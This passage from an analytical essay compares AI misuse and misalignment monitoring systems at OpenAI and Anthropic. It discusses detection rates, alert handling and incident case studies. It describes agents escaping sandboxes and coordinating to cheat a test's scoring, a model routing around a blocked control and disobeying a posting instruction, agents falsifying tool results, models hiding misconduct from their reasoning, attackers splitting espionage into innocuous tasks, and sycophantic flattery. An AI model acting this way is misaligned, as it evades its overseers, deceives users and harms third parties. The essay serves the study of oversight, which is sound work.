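With only ten cases in the sample, the estimate is rough. The true number of misses could plausibly lie between about 100 and 370, which puts the detection rate between 45% and 76%. The calculation also counts only failures that the later layers can recognise. If the reviewer and the investigator miss the same failures as the probes, bad episodes in the sample will go uncounted.

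OpenAI pools the verdicts on its random samples across the deployment period to learn about the monitor, which doesn't require comparing the contents of any two episodes. These samples can show what the first layer overlooked. Anthropic's reviewers also used random samples, but took them from the interactions of users whose reports already looked suspicious, so the samples could show whether a report was exaggerated.

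### Counting flags during training

OpenAI also pools verdicts to learn about the model. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company tracks misalignment flags from one training step to the next. Suppose the monitor flags 20 of 10,000 episodes at one point in training and 45 of 10,000 later. If the episodes are independent and the true rate has not changed, a rise this large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 500. No single flagged episode shows the rise, since flagged episodes occur at both points.

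The comparison is fair only if the tasks and the monitor stay the same. A new version of the monitor could double the number of flags even if the model hasn't changed. If the number falls, the model may be behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour better.

Training can cause the second of these. If a model receives less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning but still engage in it. OpenAI has observed this in earlier research, so when an episode triggers a monitor during training, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the episode in the training data. The monitors run alongside training without pausing it.

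This policy keeps the evidence useful but gives up an obvious way to discourage bad behaviour. It may also not be enough. Diario TI reports that OpenAI believes advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. If so, monitors will have to rely more on probes, the agent's actions and records outside the transcript.

### The Hugging Face replay and the September escape

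OpenAI tested what its expanded system would have done in July by running it on the behaviour recorded during the Hugging Face incident. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune reports that OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene.

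The replay is good evidence that the new monitors recognise this incident, but much weaker evidence that four layers are better than one, because the comparison is with evaluations in which these monitors were off. Any reasonable monitor might have raised an alarm hours before the breach. OpenAI also expanded the system in response to the incident, so the replay tested the monitors on a case their designers already knew. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

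OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had optimised the prompt for Sol. OpenAI did not publish detection rates, so the size of the difference is unknown. An outside review of the earlier version by METR and Redwood Research, published in October 2026, found gaps in its coverage.

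Unlike the replay, a real escape in September tested the system on an event that its designers had not already studied. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to examine it three minutes later.

Although the alert came quickly, the run was stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI looked further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in this way, not all of which the monitors had given the expected severity. Some alerts had been misread as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though requests had gone out.

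That mistake shows why layer 3 uses evidence from outside the transcript. If an agent queries an outside service and gets a useless answer, its transcript may read as if the attempt was blocked. A network log shows the outgoing request regardless of the answer. Monitoring a larger unit would not necessarily have helped, since every transcript in it could have the same ambiguity.

### How the systems compare

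The four monitors differ most in when they run and what they can do with a verdict:

| | Anthropic's summaries (2025) | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Enough interactions to summarise together | End of a session | New steps in a running session | New activity for the probes; end of a turn or condensing of history for the reviewer in the most closely watched work |
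| Main unit of the verdict | One user's activity | One episode | The episode so far | A moment, then an episode; recurring patterns across cases |
| Consequence | Human review, then a warning or ban | Human review | Pause, and the user decides | Alert to staff, sometimes an automatic pause |
| Published result | 96% of summaries accurate enough, 98% complete enough | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions | More misaligned actions caught in a small replay | Alert after about 30 minutes in a replay and 15 minutes in a real escape |

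None of these results is a detection rate on a representative set of failures, so they cannot show which system is best, but they do show that each developer uses more than one unit. Anthropic checks single interactions for known harms and reads hundreds together to find other harms. OpenAI's October system starts with the smallest unit and reads more only when there is a reason to. The July monitor, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, uses the history of an episode to decide whether the agent may continue.

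### Alerts and the people who read them

Every alert that reaches a person takes time to investigate, so the number of alerts a team can handle limits how sensitive its monitor can be. Snowflake, a cloud-data company, reports that its session-level detector flagged 610 sessions, of which 21 were confirmed cases. At that precision of 3.4%, reviewers had to examine about 29 sessions for each confirmed case. If each session took ten minutes to review, finding one confirmed case would take nearly five hours.

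This precision can be acceptable if the cases are serious and the reviewers have time. Snowflake's figure covers only the cases that the detector flagged.

The same precision would be too low if each alert woke someone at night. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does not page its staff around the clock for all work because of false alarms. Only alerts from training the most advanced models can page staff at any hour. For most other work, paging is limited to office hours, and for internal Codex traffic it is switched off. Where paging is on, high-priority security alerts usually reach the responsible teams within 15 minutes.

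These limits make the Hugging Face replay less reassuring. The agents in that incident were in an evaluation, and under the October rules alerts from evaluations would page staff only during office hours. An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice the warning time in the replay. The agents would have had time to complete the breach even though the monitor had detected the escape after half an hour.

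An automatic pause avoids the wait. Some critical alerts can already pause the affected work, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm would then interrupt a run instead of someone's night's sleep, which may be easier to accept. If the September alert had counted as critical under such a rule and the reviewer had not dismissed it, the run would have stopped about 45 minutes after the escape.

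### The cost of reading

Anthropic's system uses most of its computing power early in the process, while OpenAI's uses most of it late. In Anthropic's method, hierarchical summarisation, a language model reads every monitored interaction in full. For the user with 300 interactions, the first summaries take 15 million tokens and the report on the user takes 90,000, or 0.6% as many. Once the summaries exist, reaching a verdict on the user therefore takes very little extra computation. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that a small classifier for single interactions needs much less computing power than hierarchical summarisation.

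OpenAI's probes can add little computation because they use numbers that the model has to compute anyway. In the example with a million episodes, the reviewer reads the 20,000 that the probes flagged and the 49,000 in the random sample, or 69,000 in total. Suppose it passes 2% of these, or 1,380, to the investigator, and each investigation takes as much work as 20 ordinary readings. The total work is then equivalent to about 97,000 readings, less than a tenth of the million needed to read every episode. Reading the random sample accounts for about half of that work.

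OpenAI forgoes those savings when training its most advanced models and for internal Codex use, where it skips the probes and has a language model review all the traffic. This is reasonable if failures there would be especially serious. It also means that a probe error cannot keep the reviewer from seeing a case, although the reviewer can still make errors.

### Stored data and privacy

Larger units require the operator to keep more data for longer. OpenAI's investigative agent needs the full history of a session, and a report on one of Anthropic's users may draw on hundreds of conversations. Keeping records for longer can also let the operator find incidents it missed at the time. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal without authorisation on 18 June 2026, and that the company discovered this only on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity.

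Even a short summary can be as private as the original conversation. For example, "User asked for help to hide a pregnancy from her employer" reveals the sensitive part. Anthropic therefore applies the same access rules to summaries as to conversations, and allows only its Safeguards team to use hierarchical summarisation. The method also reduces how much people have to read. Sumers and colleagues thought that having staff look through traffic no classifier had flagged would be impractical and a potential privacy problem. With their method, a model summarises that traffic, and people open conversations only when a report gives them reason to.

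OpenAI limits human access further when it monitors customers. A version of its October system monitors external use of tools by models that have crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety rules. The system does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

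This arrangement works well when the agent acts against the customer's wishes, because the customer has a strong reason to respond. It works less well for misuse, since the person who receives the alert may be the one misusing the model. An alert to an employer's security team helps if the culprit is an employee, but not if the whole account belongs to an attacker.

Some customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. OpenAI honours these agreements in its monitoring, which can limit the context available to the monitor. A probe can still classify the model's activity as it occurs, and a reviewer can still read whatever the current request contains. But without the earlier conversations, a monitor cannot detect that an apparently harmless request completes a series that began last week, so monitoring for these customers is largely limited to the current request.

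## What incidents show about the unit of monitoring

Companies have described five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail that we can ask three questions about each: in which unit the first clear sign of failure appeared, what monitoring was running at the time, and whether monitoring another unit would have caught the failure sooner.

### An agent that kept looking for a way round

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed behaviour by a long-running internal model that had led it to build a monitor that can pause an agent's work. Many of its earlier controls judged single actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a control blocked its first attempt, the model worked around it through steps that, according to OpenAI, could each look acceptable,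 although nobody would have approved the outcome.

This is a composed failure, and OpenAI uses it to argue for monitoring whole episodes. But the model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to get round the control. A response-level monitor that read those comments could have raised an alarm. The controls may have failed because they checked only what the model did, not what it wrote.

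The blocked attempt was also a warning. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat a second attempt by another route as a red flag. A monitor could apply this rule to each action if it kept a record of earlier refusals. The rule would also produce false alarms, since agents often have good reasons to try another route.

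One of the same model's failures was concentrated in a single action. OpenAI had told it to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted them there. A check on that action could have compared the destination with OpenAI's instruction and blocked the post. A monitor that reviewed the episode only after it ended would have been too late. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

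### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they all had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it to communicate and to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat.

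The table follows the events in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last column gives the least evidence that could have revealed each problem, judging from OpenAI's description.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Smallest sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to break through Artifactory to the internet | One action |
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a file, and others began to find and write such notes | One message |
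| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory; around then, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and going online | One episode |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue | Network activity |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that Artifactory had an intruder and took it offline | System records |
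| 8 July | With the tests running again, agents got back online and set up a new message board | One episode |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | One action |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents with the breach | System records, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings |

The first clear sign therefore appeared in a single episode, about nine weeks before the breach. METR found that many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, which contradicts Arora's statement to The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually.

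Only the organisation of the attack required looking at more than one transcript. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the group. A single transcript might show an agent breaking its own test environment, but not that hundreds of others were working on the same project.

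This wider view matters most when responding to an incident, because if an operator stops only one agent, the message board remains and the other agents can carry on. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was, and the agents had a new board three days later.

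OpenAI says its misalignment monitors were not active in these tests. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding, so the incident shows a gap in coverage more than it shows which unit of monitoring works best. The security tools that were running produced an alert two weeks before the breach, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

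Even a response-level monitor might have been enough. OpenAI later applied its "auto-review", in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permission, to recorded runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate, which matters especially here because the test itself required hacking. To avoid stopping authorised work, a monitor had to distinguish attacks on systems the agent was permitted to target from attacks on other systems.

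Monitoring over a longer period could also have given a warning before the test. OpenAI reviewed records from a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages equally would have missed this change.

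Both kinds of monitoring depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified the results of some tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those it found were small tests whose preparations remained visible, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI provided.

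### Coverage and response

A better unit helps only if a monitor reads the relevant runs and someone acts on its alarms. Suppose an operator's monitors cover 60% of runs and detect 90% of the bad ones they read, and staff stop half of the runs that the monitors flag. If bad runs are equally common everywhere, the operator stops 27% of them (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50). The operator could improve any of the three factors:

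- Changing the unit so that the detection rate rises to 99% would stop about 30% of bad runs.
- Extending coverage to 95% would stop about 43%.
- Acting on every correct alarm would stop 54%.

Bad runs may also be more common among unmonitored runs. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in its cybersecurity tests to measure what the models could do, so the unmonitored runs were among the riskiest.

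The Indian Express reports that METR identified similar weaknesses in a simple monitor that reviews each action before it is taken. An action may never reach the monitor, may fall outside its criteria or may evade detection. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear an action that the monitor has flagged. Of these weaknesses, only actions falling outside the criteria and actions evading detection could be reasons to change the unit of monitoring.

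### Espionage divided into ordinary tasks

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is stronger evidence for cross-episode monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The attackers' software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and the operators claimed to be testing their clients' defences. The software also kept track of the attack and combined results from several sessions.

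Anthropic says that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, so the first sign it acted on came from activity over time. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. Request rates are easy to monitor because nobody has to read the conversations, but a high rate is weak evidence by itself, since honest companies also automate their work. The combination of targets was stronger evidence, because a security firm might test one client's database but would seldom have permission to attack technology companies, banks and government agencies in several countries at once.

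Anthropic had classifiers for cyber misuse, which it improved after the campaign. It doesn't say how long the attackers worked before it noticed them, or whether the classifiers had flagged any individual tasks. It also doesn't report a test in which a monitor judged the tasks separately and then together. Some episodes may have contained enough evidence for a monitor to flag them, unless the story about security testing misled it. In one example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted password data and created a hidden account for later access.

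After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent and banned accounts as it found them. Because the campaign used more than one account, a total for any single account would have shown only part of it. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude, so it could not observe any steps the attackers took elsewhere.

### Good averages of the wrong thing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had plenty of data from many users before the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had run standard evaluations and an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to different users and compares the results. Both generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for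 release measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers who talked to the model before its release said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results. Two days after the rollout, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day, 28 April.

More users in the A/B test would not have helped, because they would have made OpenAI even more certain that users preferred the sycophantic model. For example, if 60% of 10,000 users liked the old version and 62% of another 10,000 liked the new one, the difference would be about 2.9 times its standard error. With the same percentages and a million users in each group, it would be about 29 times its standard error.

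A different measure could have revealed the problem with much less data. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations with each version of the model and count how often it endorses a plainly bad plan. If the count rises from 50 to 100, a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 comparisons. Xu's replay, in which the user takes the opposite side of a question, could provide a similar measure without relying on what users like.

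The unit of monitoring also mattered to some extent. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. In its first post on the incident, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how interactions develop over time. A user who enjoys each flattering answer may still be worse off after a month of them. Users usually give a thumbs-up to a single response, so even an average over millions of ratings does not measure this longer-term effect.

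### Three faults behind worse answers

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's users noticed a decline in the quality of Claude's responses that the company's evaluations did not show. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three separate infrastructure faults.

One fault was easy to see in a single response. From 25 August to 2 September, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or produced obvious errors in code. A simple check for unexpected characters could have caught many of these cases on the first day. Anthropic has since added such a check to its deployment tests.

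Another fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

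An overall average hides such a fault. Suppose Claude completes 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. A standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need:

| Comparison | Difference in success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---:|---:|
| All traffic before and after the fault, 0.8% affected | 0.08 points | about 3.9 million |
| All traffic before and after the fault, 16% affected | 1.6 points | about 10,000 |
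| Right servers and wrong servers | 10 points | about 290 |

Finding the fault by grouping traffic by server takes thousands of times less work than comparing all traffic in August. Grouping by user would also help, because each user's requests tended to stay on the same server. But an operator has to choose a grouping before knowing what has gone wrong, and each added grouping creates more chances for false alarms.

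The third fault affected how Claude selected the next piece of text. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single good answer did not show that the system was working correctly. Repeated tests with fixed prompts, like those used to detect changes in a model, are better suited to finding such faults.

Anthropic had been using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and trial releases to small groups. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the faults harder to measure. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This improves coverage, because an evaluation cannot detect a routing error if its requests never take the faulty route.

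One cause of a similar decline in spring 2026 was a fault that depended on what had happened earlier in the episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Claude Code began to discard its earlier reasoning after every turn, but only in sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A test that used short, uninterrupted sessions could never trigger the fault, however many sessions it included.

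### Where an episode ends when agents start other agents

The boundary of an episode becomes unclear when an agent delegates work. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts three other agents, and each refunds $180 for the same $540 coat. Each of their transcripts contains one payment below the $200 limit, and the first agent's transcript may contain only three messages saying that the work is done. If the shop treats each transcript as an episode, no episode-level monitor will detect that the refund needed a manager's approval.

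A better approach would treat everything that follows from the customer's request as one episode. Each new agent would receive the original limits and an identifier for the task, and the monitor would keep a running total of payments under that identifier. The monitor could then block the second payment, which would bring the total to $360. The episode would end only when the last agent or program had stopped, even if the first agent had already reported success.

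Such an episode can grow quickly. If every agent starts three others, the first agent and the next four generations produce 121 transcripts, and a monitor may have to rely on totals and summaries for most of them. The episode's boundary also affects coverage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which no monitor covered the workloads its agents had launched.

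OpenAI had launched the agents in the Hugging Face incident separately, and they found each other through the message board, so tracing which agent started which would not have connected them. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments originating with a single coordinator. Information also outlasted the runs that produced it. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain control of Artifactory.

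An operator could therefore also link episodes when one agent reads something another has written. This rule needs limits, because if downloading the same software package counted as a link, almost every run in the company would belong to one episode. A link is more informative when the agents' tasks gave them no reason to communicate.

Sometimes no operator has all the records. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI's staff linked the breach to one of its models four days later, partly because credentials they had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Arora expects this problem to grow as agents from different companies work with each other.

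### What case reports cannot show

Published incidents are a biased sample because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Suppose a company notices 80 of its 100 concentrated failures and 10 of its 100 diffuse ones. Its reports would contain eight times as many concentrated failures, although both kinds were equally common. A company without a cross-episode monitor may never record the failures that only such a monitor could detect. The five incidents therefore cannot show how often each unit is the right one.

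Claims about what another monitor would have caught also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI ran its auto-review experiment on recorded runs from an incident it already understood. A fair test would mix those runs with ordinary ones and count false alarms too.

The accounts come mostly from the companies concerned, which have reasons to describe their mistakes favourably. METR's investigation is a partial exception. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

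Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Yet METR itself has argued that an independent investigation should establish which safeguards were active during an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Readers therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own description of its monitoring to learn which units it monitored.

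Searching old records can uncover some failures that nobody noticed at the time. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to review 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. Such a review could supply some of the missing counts, at least for failures that left a record and that the reviewing models can detect.
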